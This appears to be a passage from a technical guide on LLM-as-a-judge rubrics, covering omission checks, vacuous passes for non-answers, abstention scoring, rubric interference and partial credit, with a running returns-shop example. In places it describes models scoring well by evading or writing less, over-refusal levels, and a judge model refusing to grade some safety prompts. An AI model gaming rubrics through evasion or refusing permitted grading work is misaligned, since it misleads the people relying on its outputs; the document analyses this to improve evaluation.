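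Finding omissions doesn't necessarily require a long series of steps. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, compared three ways of listing which facts from a set of source texts a response covers and which it omits. They checked the lists for 50 responses by hand:

| Method | Fully correct lists |
|---|---|
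| One call that lists the covered and missing facts directly | 88% |
| Write questions about the facts, answer them from each text and compare the answers | 66% |
| Split all the texts into single statements and compare the statements with each other | 48% |

They suspect that the single-statement method did worst because the model compared the statements without their context. Fox and colleagues' method avoids this problem by checking each fact against the note. The single call's advantage did not hold on another dataset, where the question method did significantly better than the single call with three of five models and significantly worse with only one.

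### Who decides what a complete answer contains

Reference-side checking requires a reference that contains what the answer needs and little else. Many questions people ask chatbots have no such reference, so the judge has to decide what a complete answer would include.

In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges rate 540 chatbot answers to medical questions, in which clinicians had marked harmful omissions. The judges used a three-point scale, a five-point scale with described levels, and a checklist that a model wrote for each question. The researchers measured AUC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, which is 0.5 for a judge that guesses. All the methods scored between 0.49 and 0.56, and the checklists scored 0.50 or 0.51 with all three judges.

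Detailed checks didn't help when the judge had to infer what the clinicians considered essential. In one case, both the clinician and the judge called an answer about exercise in pregnancy incomplete, but for different reasons. The clinician cited a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge cited the omission of conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Their reasons fully matched for only 24.6% of the answers that both called incomplete.

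Researchers who evaluate search systems deal with this by agreeing on the list beforehand. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) describes a "nugget bank", a set of short pieces of information that a response should contain. The judge only decides whether a response expresses each nugget. Every nugget has an importance category, such as must-have or should-have, so a response can leave out a minor detail without failing. The bank can also include information to avoid. For the shop, the must-have nuggets would be the label, the receipt and the deadline, and one nugget to avoid would be "Customers have 60 days." Like any checklist, the bank covers only what the people who wrote it thought to include.

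### Splitting a response to find false claims

Splitting the response doesn't reliably help find false claims either. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports an experiment in which a model split each claim into smaller facts, typically two to four, and accepted the claim only if a document supported all of them. GPT-4's performance hardly changed, and the results for specialised fact-checking models were mixed. The extra checks made the process two to four times as expensive.

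Whether splitting a claim helps may depend on the evidence the judge receives with each part. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 by 0.06 on a dataset that supplied matching evidence for each part. When every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim, splitting made almost no difference. On another dataset, it lowered macro F1 by 0.07. So if the shop's judge splits a reply into a claim about deadlines and a claim about postage, it may need the policy paragraph for each. These findings fit Zhang's results on TruthfulQA, where candidate-side checking beat the holistic design by at most 3.25 points.

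### Checklists for open-ended requests

A request such as "Make this email more professional" has no single right answer and gives a judge few claims to verify, but a checklist can still divide the evaluation into smaller questions. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested whether this improves on an overall judgment.

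GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways. The baseline prompt asked for precise yes-or-no questions about the request. A second prompt also asked the model to consider possible answers. A third asked for half as many questions as the baseline, and a fourth for one and a half times as many. In the fifth method, the model criticised and revised its baseline checklist. The sixth used the prompt from Cook and colleagues' TICK, without its examples. Eight judges used the checklists to pick the better response in 885 pairs from LLMBar, a dataset with human preferences, and to score 250 InFoBench responses from 1 to 5.

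The researchers also tried using a checklist only when the judge's repeated assessments disagreed. Each judge first compared a pair of responses ten times without a checklist. The disagreement value was the number of votes for the less popular response, so a seven-to-three split gave a value of 3. The judge used a checklist only if this value reached a threshold, and they tried thresholds from 1 to 5. When the judge scored responses instead of choosing between them, they measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the ten scores.

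On pairs, selective use brought statistically significant gains in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method. The gains depended heavily on the judge:

| Judge | Checklist methods with a significant gain |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 of 6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 3 of 6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Mistral Small 24B, Ministral 8B, Llama 3.1 8B | None |

In direct scoring, checklists produced no significant gain in any combination, though a test on 250 responses could have missed a small one. No way of writing checklists was best throughout. Still, six of the eight judges were least accurate when comparing pairs without a checklist, which gives checklists some support. But using them selectively takes a lot of computation, because the judge has to make ten assessments first to determine whether a checklist is needed.

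A checklist can make a judge worse by adding requirements that aren't part of the task. In one InFoBench task, the response only had to name the programming language of a line of code. The checklist included whether the response recognised "printf" as characteristic of C, so a response that only named the right language could fail. With this checklist, Qwen2.5 7B's score moved further from the human score.

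Furuhashi and colleagues examined the checklist questions that most reduced agreement with people and judged more than 85% of them usable. Of those, 77% matched criteria that people had written themselves. People may not apply all of their own criteria when they choose a winner or give an overall score, so disagreement with them doesn't always mean the checklist is wrong.

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, tested more directly whether the format or the content of a rubric matters. Their judges graded security reports on simulated cloud systems, into which the researchers had planted known problems. The same checks appeared either as a checklist, in which a report had to pass every item, or as a paragraph for the judge to apply as a whole:

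| Rubric | Correct reports passed, as a checklist | Correct reports passed, as a paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Six checks written by a researcher | 95.8% | 97.9% |
| Twelve checks written by a model | 4.2% | 4.2% |

Both rubrics caught every flawed report in either format. The model's checks failed nearly all the correct reports because they required unnecessary content, such as advice on how to fix a problem. With equally detailed instructions, splitting the grade made almost no difference here.

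Judges asked for an overall verdict without specific criteria made the opposite error. They passed every correct report, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 also passed every report that had missed a planted problem, and Opus 5.5 passed 75% of them. Both models are newer than the ones Zhang used, but they still need to be asked about completeness.

The format mattered more on RAGTruth, a set of answers in which people had marked statements that the source texts don't support. With ten general checks for faithfulness, the judge caught 95.0% of the unfaithful answers but passed only 41.2% of the faithful ones. When asked for an overall verdict without criteria, it caught 88.1% and passed 80.6%. One check forbade any inference beyond what the source directly supports, and more than half of the faithful answers to questions failed it. People had accepted these inferences, which are often needed to combine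 several passages into one answer. When the judge read the same ten checks as a paragraph, it passed 75.0% of the faithful answers, because a single doubtful inference no longer failed the whole answer.

### Nothing false or nothing missing

Much of the disagreement arises because "supported" can mean either that an answer contains nothing false or that it also leaves nothing out. Checking the answer's claims one by one suits the first meaning, though the gain over an overall verdict is small and uncertain. Checking the answer for each of the reference's claims suits the second, provided the reference contains only what the answer needs. The shop requires answers to be both accurate and complete, so its judge could give a separate verdict on each.

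Existing tests can't show how an overall score would compare with either kind of list if the instructions were equally clear. Dejl and colleagues point out that benchmarks for factual recall usually lack responses labeled for completeness. Zhang's constructed answers have such labels, but none of them covers the whole reference and then adds a false claim. A reference-side judge might well accept such an answer, because it isn't instructed to check anything outside the reference.

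A better experiment would use answers that models wrote to real questions. Independent graders would first agree on which facts each answer needs. Then, without seeing the judges' verdicts, they would mark separately whether the answer contains anything false and whether it leaves out a needed fact. Every judge would receive the same definitions of accuracy and completeness, and the same output field for missing facts.

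If Zhang's hypothesis is right, candidate-side checking should be best at finding false claims, and reference-side checking at finding omissions. If the overall judge does as well as both, the earlier gaps probably came from unclear instructions, and the overall verdict, which needs less computation, would be enough.

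## How a rubric should score a response that answers nothing

A non-answer is a response that doesn't address the question, such as "Please ring our support line", a refusal, an evasion, an empty text or a repetition of the question. It can be free of errors because it contains nothing to check. The support-line reply gets four marks under the shop's first rubric, two for correctness and two for clarity.

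A response that answers nothing is usually short, polite and fluent, so it scores well on clarity and any other criterion that ignores content. A judge can also mistake its caution for accuracy. For example, "Return conditions may vary" isn't wrong, but it doesn't help the customer.

"Every claim in this reply is true" is true of a reply with no claims, just as "every kettle in this box works" is true of an empty box. When a judge counts a criterion as met because the response contains nothing that could fail it, the result is a vacuous pass. The judge has applied the rubric correctly, and a better model following the same rubric would give the same marks, so the remedy is to change the rubric.

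### Vacuous passes in working rubrics

*VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) describes a judge at the job site Indeed that compares AI-written text about job seekers with their résumés. One criterion is whether the text makes any factual claims about the person. If it makes none, the later criteria for accuracy count as met. The prompt for checking accuracy contains the same rule, so a judge that finds no claims to list answers "YES" because there is "nothing to be inaccurate about". A text that only wishes the candidate luck therefore gets the same verdict for accuracy as one with ten verified claims.

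Counting a text without claims as accurate may suit Indeed if the aim is to catch invented qualifications. But it is misleading for comparing two models, because the model that writes less about candidates will look more accurate. Also, if the judge overlooks a claim in the first check, nobody verifies it, and any error in it can go unnoticed. GPT-4.1-mini correctly judged whether a text made claims in 96.2% of cases with a single broad question and in 98.7% with step-by-step checks. The step-by-step checks also raised the share of correct verdicts on the accuracy criterion from 80.5% to 88.1%. But the two prompts differ in much more than how they treat texts without claims, so these gains are weak evidence about the effect of that rule.

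Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers ready-made prompts for judging responses. AWS's *Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.0* lists the prompts for one judge model, and several of them settle in advance how to grade an evasive response:

| Measure | Rule in the prompt | Score for "I can't help with that" |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | An evasive response without information is faithful by default. | 4 out of 4 |
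| Following instructions | A purely evasive response gets "Yes". | 1 out of 1 |
| Professional style and tone | A simple evasion usually gets the top rating. | Usually 4 out of 4 |
| Logical coherence | If no reasoning is required, the rating is "Yes" by default. | 4 out of 4 if no reasoning is required |
| Completeness, with a reference answer | The rating depends on whether the input contained enough information to answer. | Low if it did, high if it didn't |

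Bedrock has a separate prompt for each measure, and its prompts for completeness and helpfulness can lower an evasion's score. The defaults cause problems when a developer looks only at faithfulness or averages all the measures into one score.

Leaving out the default doesn't solve the problem. AWS's *Amazon Nova Premier*, which lists the prompts for a different judge, has the same rules for coherence and following instructions but no rule about evasions under faithfulness. The judge rates how much of the answer's information is in the context, from "none" (0) to "all" (4). Both descriptions are literally true of an answer with no information, so the same non-answer could get either the lowest score or the highest.

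### How judges graded dummy answers

A judge may also pass a non-answer when nothing in its instructions justifies that. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested this with trivia questions. The judges saw the correct answers and had to reply with a single word, "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers replaced the real responses with "Yes" for every question, then "Sure", then the question itself, all of which the judges should have marked incorrect.

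The judges generally rejected the repeated question but were less reliable on "Yes" and "Sure". Llama 2 70B passed many dummy answers, although its verdicts on ordinary answers agreed fairly well with people's. Thakur and colleagues suspect that a judge given an unrelated word may grade one of the reference answers instead. Leniency could also explain the result. They modelled each judge as reaching the right verdict with some fixed probability and guessing otherwise. They estimated that, when guessing, Llama 2 70B marked answers "correct" 99% of the time, compared with 69% for GPT-4 Turbo.

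Judges also had trouble with real non-answers. In a sample of 900 answers from a small model, the researchers put wrong responses such as "I'm sorry but I do not know the answer to that question" in a leftover category. GPT-4 Turbo marked only 20% of this category as incorrect and Llama 3 70B only 40%, but the category contained at most 11 responses.

These judges are several generations old, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the test on current models. Teams can easily run it on their own judge, since the judge should never pass "Yes" as an answer to such questions.

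### Scoring a reply with no claims

Suppose a customer asks how to return a faulty kettle. The reference answer makes four claims: print the label from the account page, enclose the receipt, post the parcel within 30 days, and the shop refunds the postage. The assistant could give one of these answers:

- **Answer A** gives all four claims.
- **Answer B** mentions only the label and the receipt.
- **Answer C** is "Please ring our support line".
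- **Answer D** covers all four points but gives the deadline as 60 days.

Precision is again the share of an answer's claims that are correct. Coverage replaces recall in F1 and is the share of the reference's four claims that the answer gives correctly.

| Answer | Correct claims | False claims | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
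| C | 0 | 0 | undefined (0/0) | 0 | 0 (by convention) |
| D | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A scoring program needs a rule for undefined precision (0/0). If it counts 0/0 as 1, Answer C, the reply about the support line, ties with the perfect answer and beats Answer D, which gives three correct claims. The average precision of the four answers is then 0.94. The average is 0.92 if the program leaves Answer C out and 0.69 if it counts Answer C as 0.

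F1 correctly puts Answer C last, removing the reward for making no claims. But it doesn't account for how serious an error is, so it ranks Answer D above Answer B, even though a customer who trusts the 60-day deadline could lose the refund.

Published fact-checking methods score abstentions differently. FActScore leaves them out of its average, so a model can raise its score by abstaining. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and also report how often each model responded, which was 85.8% of the prompts for ChatGPT and 99.5% for the older InstructGPT. If abstentions counted as zero, ChatGPT's score would fall from 58.3% to 50.0% and InstructGPT's from 42.5% to 42.3%, reducing ChatGPT's lead from 15.8 points to 7.7.

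SAFE's formula, which Song and colleagues adopt for VeriScore, gives 0 to any response without a supported claim, so an abstention scores the same as a response whose claims are all unsupported. Zero would also be the wrong score for some good responses, such as stories, which aren't supposed to report facts. Song and colleagues found only 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's stories, and they compare models only on tasks that call for factual answers.

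*It's All Training* (2026) uses FActScore to compare models on 500 subjects from Wikipedia. If either model's response contains no facts to score, the significance test leaves out that subject for both models. Neither model gains precision by not answering, but the comparison may then cover mainly the easier subjects. The paper also reports the average number of facts per response, which helps readers spot a model that scores well by writing little.

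### Repairs to the rubric

One fix is to add a gate, a first step that can decide the score before the judge considers anything else. The shop could write: "First decide whether the reply tells the customer anything about how to return the kettle. If it doesn't, give a total of 0 and stop." The reply about the support line would then get 0 instead of 4. Indeed's first check does the opposite and passes a text that makes no claims.

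*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule that counted a response as inaccurate if it didn't address the user's request about a supplied document. Three judge models decided whether each response did. Without this rule, a response counted as accurate if every claim in it matched the prompt and document or needed no support, so vague responses could pass. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell, and the response says only that the company faced challenges.

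The gate lowered the average scores of nine models by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost the most, dropping from 85.8% to 82.9% and from first place to second. But its difference from the other leading model was within the margin of error both before and after.

The effect was small partly because a response was disqualified only if all three judges rejected it. The judges were also poor at this task, and were right only 67.1 to 69.6% of the time. Their error rates imply that the test set had 300 responses of one kind and 150 of the other, so always choosing the more common kind would have been right 66.7% of the time. If the non-answers were the less common kind, as the small effect on scores suggests, each judge missed 63 to 81% of them. All three judges were models from 2024, and newer ones may do better. A team that adds a gate should still test it separately, because one wrong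 verdict at the gate decides the whole score.

A coverage criterion requires the judge to check whether the response contains what it should. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses one for questions about images. People list the essential facts for each question, and the judge decides separately whether the response covers them and whether it contradicts anything. A response counts as accurate only if it passes both checks. Of 15 models, GPT-5 mini ranked first for avoiding contradictions but fifth for accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked fifth for avoiding contradictions and first for accuracy. A leaderboard that checked only for contradictions would have favoured the models that left more out.

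When a rubric uses one overall score, the description of its lowest level can include non-answers. On the shop's anchored scale, a reply with none of the steps already gets a 1. But a reply with a 60-day deadline also gets a 1, so the score doesn't show which fault occurred.

The judge could also mark a criterion "not applicable" and leave it out of the average. If the shop did this with correctness, the reply about the support line would have 0 out of 2 for completeness and 2 out of 2 for clarity. Its score would fall from 67% to 50%, which is still too high. If the rubric also had no completeness criterion, the score would be 100%. "Not applicable" is safer when it depends on the question instead of the response. AWS does this in its criterion for following instructions, where "Not applicable" means the user gave no explicit instructions.

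Finally, non-answers can have their own label. In SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, the judge labels each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same template, which gives the judge examples of all three labels. Labeling non-answers separately allows their score to be decided later, but the label's definition affects which ones are counted. AWS has a separate "Refusal" measure that excludes irrelevant responses that don't explicitly decline, so it would miss many evasions.

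Of these repairs, only the gate seems to have a published before-and-after comparison on the same responses. That comparison measures how far the scores moved, but not whether they moved closer to human grades. The evidence for coverage criteria comes mainly from incomplete answers. Two studies, one by Zhang and one by Fox and colleagues, found that checking for each expected fact catches more omissions. A non-answer omits every fact, so it should be easier to catch, but neither study tested that. The bottom anchor, the "not applicable" verdict and the separate label for non-answers are supported only by reasoning.

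### When "I don't know" is the right answer

If a rubric gives zero to both non-answers and wrong answers, a model that doesn't know the answer loses nothing by guessing. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of grading rewards models for guessing when they should admit uncertainty.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 mark, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c marks. A guess with probability p of being right earns on average

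p − c(1 − p)

Suppose a rubric gives 1 mark for a right answer and 0 for no answer, and deducts c marks for a wrong answer. A model that has probability p of being right will score higher on average by guessing than by not answering when p > c / (1 + c). With no penalty, any chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile. With a 1-mark penalty, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a 3-mark penalty, more than 75%.

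Cheng and colleagues tested models on 2,104 factual questions without web search, using SimpleQA's labels plus an "unknown" label for when the judge is unsure. Their results show how much the choice of measure matters. The table gives percentages. The percentage of wrong answers is 100% minus the correct and unattempted answers, so it may include a few "unknown" verdicts.

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Wrong | Correct when attempted | F1 |
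|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.0 | 1.9 | 41.1 | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 13.3 | 31.0 | 64.3 | 59.7 |
| o4 mini | 20.4 | 10.5 | 69.1 | 22.9 | 21.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.6 | 16.4 | 49.6 | 24.2 |

o4 mini has a higher share of correct answers than GPT-5 mini, but it also gave wrong answers about four times as often. Subtracting one mark for each wrong answer would put GPT-5 mini close to 0 and o4 mini at −48.7. Counting only attempted questions also favours GPT-5 mini, but a model could score 100% on that measure by answering one easy question correctly and declining all the others.

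F1 here combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly, but it still rewards some bad guesses. If a model attempts M of N questions and gets R right, its F1 is 2R / (N + M). One more guess raises this on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. For GPT-5, that threshold is about 30%. A shop that loses customers over wrong deadlines would probably want a much higher one.

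A penalty for errors is enough for trivia, where every question has an answer. In other settings, the judge also has to decide whether the model had a good reason not to answer. AWS's completeness prompt with a reference answer tells the judge to check this against the input. If a response says the input lacks the necessary information, the judge should call it complete if that's true and incomplete if it isn't. But the prompt also tells the judge to ignore whether the information in a response is correct, so an invented answer could count as complete too, and accuracy needs a separate check.

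The shop could apply the same idea with these anchors:

| Verdict | What the judge looks for | Example | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The policy contains the answer, and the reply gives it. | Asked about the deadline: "You have 30 days from delivery." | 1 |
| Warranted abstention | The policy doesn't contain the answer, and the reply makes that clear. | Asked about repairs: "Our returns policy doesn't cover repairs. Please ring our support line." | 1 |
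| Evasion | The policy contains the answer, but the reply doesn't give it. | Asked about the deadline: "Please ring our support line." | 0 |
| Error | The reply contradicts the policy or states a rule that isn't in it. | Asked about the deadline: "You have 60 days." | −1 |

The judge needs the policy to apply these anchors, because sending a customer to the support line can be helpful or evasive depending on the policy. Partial answers would need a level between the first and third verdicts. The order of the lowest levels can also reward guessing. On the *Beyond Recall* scale, a refusal gets 1 and a wrong prediction gets 2. That may be acceptable in a test of predictions, but it would encourage the shop's assistant to invent deadlines.

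These anchors work because the judge can check the policy. When a model has to answer from memory and gives no answer, the judge can't tell whether it was uncertain or unwilling to try. The judge can only record that the model didn't attempt the question, and rely on the penalty for errors to discourage guessing.

Refusals of harmful requests need a different test, because the model may know the answer and still be right to withhold it. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, give a judge five levels of refusal. Level 1 is a direct answer, level 2 is a partial answer or a safe alternative, and level 3 is a plain refusal. At level 4, the response also cites a policy, and at level 5 it refuses even safe related requests or lectures the user. These levels are easy to observe, but they only measure how strongly a model refuses. A level 3 refusal could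 be right for a request to blackmail someone and wrong for a question about kettles, so the rubric should also have the judge decide whether the request warranted a refusal.

### When the judge refuses to grade

The judge can also fail to answer. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) used a Claude model as a judge when evaluating a small language model for Brazilian Portuguese. The judge was meant to score responses to six safety prompts from 1 to 10, but for two of the prompts it refused to give a score, whatever the response contained.

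The service returned each refusal as a normal reply, not as an error. The evaluation program then averaged the remaining scores, and the report didn't show that the average came from four prompts instead of six. The researchers searched their earlier work and found the same problem in all eight results files from this benchmark.

Missing scores make such averages much less certain. The new Manacá model averaged 9.00 on the four graded prompts. Scores of 1 on the other two would have lowered its average to 6.33, and scores of 10 would have raised it to 9.33. The best competitor averaged 9.75, with a possible range of 6.83 to 9.83. Because the ranges overlap, the averages can't show which model handled the six prompts better.

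The judge refused the same two prompts for every model, so all the models were compared on the same four prompts. If a judge refused only when a response was harmful, the worst responses would drop out of the average and an unsafe model would look safer than it is. Scoring those responses zero wouldn't reliably fix this, since the judge may have refused because of the user's prompt.

Menezes and colleagues now show the number of graded items beside each average and count the judge's refusals for each model. They also recommend recording the refusal rate for each item, which would reveal prompts that the judge never grades. A person or a different judge could then score the ungraded responses.

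## How criteria should be asked and added up

After writing its checks, the shop has to decide whether the judge will answer them all in one call, whether a reply can partly meet a check, and how to combine the verdicts into a score. The same checks can produce very different grades depending on these decisions.

### One call or a call for each criterion

Huynh and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on school essays and on the 250 InFoBench responses that three experts had graded with both an overall score and a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The essays covered three topics. One group of raters had given them overall scores, and another had scored four or five qualities, such as organisation and word choice.

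The table shows Kendall's tau between the judges and the experts on the InFoBench responses:

| How the judge graded | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, no examples | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Overall score, three examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |
| Each question in its own call | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Each question in its own call, three examples | 0.471 | 0.426 |
| All questions in one call | 0.167 | 0.166 |

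The judges leaned heavily towards "yes" when they were given all the questions in one call. Asking the questions in separate calls brought the spread of their answers closer to the experts'. Huynh and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, in which a judge forms a view of the response early and answers the remaining questions to fit it.

The table somewhat exaggerates the differences because it compares overall scores with the experts' overall scores, but yes-or-no answers with the experts' yes-or-no answers. Huynh and colleagues also converted each judge's answers into a share of "yes" and compared that with the experts' overall scores. By this measure, GPT-4o reached 0.536 with an overall score, 0.474 with separate calls and 0.34 with one call. The order is the same as in the table, but the single call does less badly.

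On the essays, the number of calls mattered much less. Across the two judges and 13 qualities, separate calls agreed significantly better with people in 17 of 26 comparisons. A single call did significantly better in four, all with GPT-4o. No difference was larger than 0.06. InFoBench averages 4.5 questions per instruction, about as many as the essays have qualities, so the number of criteria probably doesn't explain why the instruction-following results were so much worse.

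### Verdicts that depend on the other criteria

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) examines what happens inside a single call. Rubric interference occurs when a judge's verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria in the prompt, although the response stays the same. A judge M without interference would satisfy

M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r]

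Here c is the conversation, and R and R′ are any two lists of criteria that both include the criterion r.

The researchers tested this by comparing verdicts on a criterion when it was judged alone and when it was part of a list. They also lengthened the list, shuffled it, and added criteria from unrelated conversations. In one case, Qwen3 14B graded a plausible answer that cited no source. When it judged factuality alone, it gave the answer 3 out of 5, on the grounds that the idea was accurate. With two other criteria in the prompt, it gave 2 for factuality, and its explanation focused on the missing evidence. The comprehension score rose from 3 to 4.

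On HealthBench's medical conversations, Qwen3 32B gave the same verdict in both settings on 88.7% of criteria, but all the verdicts on a response matched for only 36% of responses. The second figure largely follows from the first. If each of ten verdicts independently has an 88.7% chance of matching, all ten match about 30% of the time. Random variation isn't the main cause of the mismatches, because repeated runs of the same prompt agreed on at least 98% of verdicts.

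Longer lists generally caused more interference, but even two criteria affected each other. Qwen3 14B changed 9.9% of its HealthBench verdicts when the prompt contained two criteria and 12.6% when it contained eight. Splitting the eight criteria into pairs would therefore have prevented only a small part of these changes.

The paper's remedy is to retrain the judge. The judge first grades a response on all the criteria in one call, writing a short analysis for each. A slowly updated copy of the judge then processes each analysis with only the relevant criterion in its prompt. Training moves the judge's word probabilities towards the copy's, so the judge learns to treat each criterion as if it were alone. The training requires no human grades. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions, the share of responses on which all of Qwen3 8B's verdicts matched rose from 22% to 59%. On HealthBench,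 Qwen3 32B's share stayed at 36%.

More consistent verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate. The researchers compared the HealthBench verdicts with those of GPT-4.1:

| Judge | Separate calls | One call | One call after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 72.9% | 77.3% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 80.1% | 79.5% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 83.0% | 81.5% | 81.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.2% | 72.6% | 75.5% |

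The two smallest judges agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they saw all the criteria together. Retraining made Qwen3 8B more consistent but lowered its agreement with GPT-4.1 by 4.2 points. The paper acknowledges that some of what counts as interference may be useful context. GPT-4.1 is itself an LLM judge, so the table doesn't show which verdicts people would prefer.

Separate calls require no training, but the judge must reread the response for every criterion. Suppose the instructions, the policy and the reply take up 1,000 tokens in total, and each of ten criteria takes up 50. The judge reads 1,500 tokens if it scores all ten criteria in one call, and 10,500, seven times as many, if it scores each in a separate call.

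Retraining still needs only a single call, but it can't be used if the judge's weights must stay fixed. The researchers used eight data-centre GPUs, and a team that switched to another model would have to train again. A new subject may not require new training, because a judge trained on ResearchQA also became more consistent on the other two datasets. The retrained judges wrote longer analyses. Qwen3 14B's output for a HealthBench response grew from 425 to 659 tokens. The method worked less well when the model reasoned before replying, raising the share of fully matching responses on ResearchQA only from 22% to 29%.

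### Examples, complexity and the comparison with an overall score

Huynh and colleagues also gave the judges background on the task and three scored essays, one high, one medium and one low. Compared with separate calls alone, this raised GPT-4o's agreement with people by 0.01 to 0.11 on each of the 13 essay qualities. Llama's agreement rose significantly on two qualities and fell significantly on three. Because the judges received the background and the examples together, the result doesn't show which helped GPT-4o.

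Examples hardly changed the yes-or-no verdicts on InFoBench, perhaps because the examples came from other instructions and answered different questions. Similarly, examples about returns might not help a shop grade repairs.

More examples weren't always better. The original overall rubrics for essays came with 10 to 18 examples. Cutting these to three lowered GPT-4o's tau from 0.437 to 0.387 on one topic and from 0.695 to 0.687 on another, but raised it from 0.629 to 0.644 on the third, where the original examples had scores but no explanations, so a long list of them may have added little.

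Huynh and colleagues suggest that splitting a grade helps most when the overall rubric is complex. The rubric for persuasive essays asks the judge to weigh elaboration, organisation, fluency and awareness of the audience together. GPT-4o's overall scores had a tau of 0.437, and four of its five scores for single qualities did better, even in one call. On the other two topics, which had simpler overall rubrics, the overall score beat most of the scores for single qualities. But Llama's overall scores reached a tau of 0.576 with the complex rubric, higher than its scores for any single quality, so complexity can't be the whole explanation.

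To compare the essay qualities with an overall score, the researchers combined them using Pareto dominance, which ranks one essay above another only if it is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. An essay with scores of 5, 5 and 2 doesn't beat one with 4, 4 and 3, because it is worse on the last quality. This rule doesn't require deciding how much each quality matters, but it leaves such pairs unranked. For InFoBench, they used the share of questions answered "yes".

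The fairest comparison is between judges that all had three examples and a common standard, the human overall scores:

| Material | GPT-4o, overall score | GPT-4o, combined criteria | Llama, overall score | Llama, combined criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essays | 0.387 | 0.401 | 0.571 | 0.470 |
| Essays about a text, first topic | 0.687 | 0.682 | 0.699 | 0.707 |
| Essays about a text, second topic | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.680 | 0.671 |
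| Responses to instructions | 0.585 | 0.459 | 0.578 | 0.424 |

Huynh and colleagues conclude that analytic rubrics don't consistently beat holistic ones. On essays, the results were close except for Llama on the persuasive essays. On responses to instructions, the holistic score was clearly better. This may be partly due to how the verdicts on individual criteria were combined. Huynh and colleagues describe Pareto dominance as giving a lower bound on agreement, and the share of "yes" answers gives a trivial requirement the same weight as the main one.

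The experts' scores, which serve as the standard, also limit what any rubric can achieve. The experts' own yes-or-no answers had a tau of only 0.534 with their overall scores. GPT-4o, given no examples, had a tau of 0.792 on responses where all three experts gave the same overall score and 0.220 where all three differed. Both judges date from 2024, and newer models may handle many questions in one call better.

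### Two levels or three

A reply that tells the customer to use "the returns label" without explaining where to find it partly meets a check about the label. A judge that can only answer "yes" or "no" has to mark the check as met or unmet, and people may choose the other answer.

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, tested whether a middle level helps. Their benchmark has 101 research questions and 2,593 criteria written by people. Three commercial research systems wrote a report on each question, and nine annotators and three LLM judges marked the criteria "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied". The table gives the range of macro F1 between judges and annotators across the three systems:

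| Judge | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.717–0.732 | 0.538–0.553 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.718–0.742 | 0.527–0.532 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.721–0.760 | 0.557–0.567 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to separate good responses from bad ones. But the prompt asked the judges for three levels, and the two-level figures come from counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied" afterwards. Merging levels this way can remove disagreements but can't create new ones. For example, if an annotator marks a criterion as partly met and the judge marks it as not met, they disagree on three levels but agree on two.

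The two columns also have different baselines. If all labels were equally common, random guessing would give a macro F1 of 0.50 with two labels and 0.33 with three. The judges averaged 0.73 and 0.55, so they beat guessing by about the same amount. The labels in the benchmark are not equally common, so this is only a rough correction. A proper test would ask one group of judges for two levels and another for three, then compare the resulting scores with people's overall preferences. The three research systems ranked in the same order with two levels as with three, though each scored 6 to 8 points lower with two.

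The wording of the criteria also affected agreement. Adding brief examples raised Gemini's two-level agreement figures by 0.012 to 0.028, but letting a model expand the criteria lowered the figures sharply.

Three levels can work well when the rubric describes each one. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) grades how AI agents act when two values conflict. For each item, the rubric describes the behaviour that earns 0, 1 or 2. Three psychologists and an LLM judge scored 100 records of agents' actions, and the judge matched the human score on 91.8% of 1,080 items. The average error was 0.09 points, so nearly all the disagreements were by a single level. The 91.8% measures exact agreement, which isn't comparable with macro F1, especially if one score was much more common than the others.

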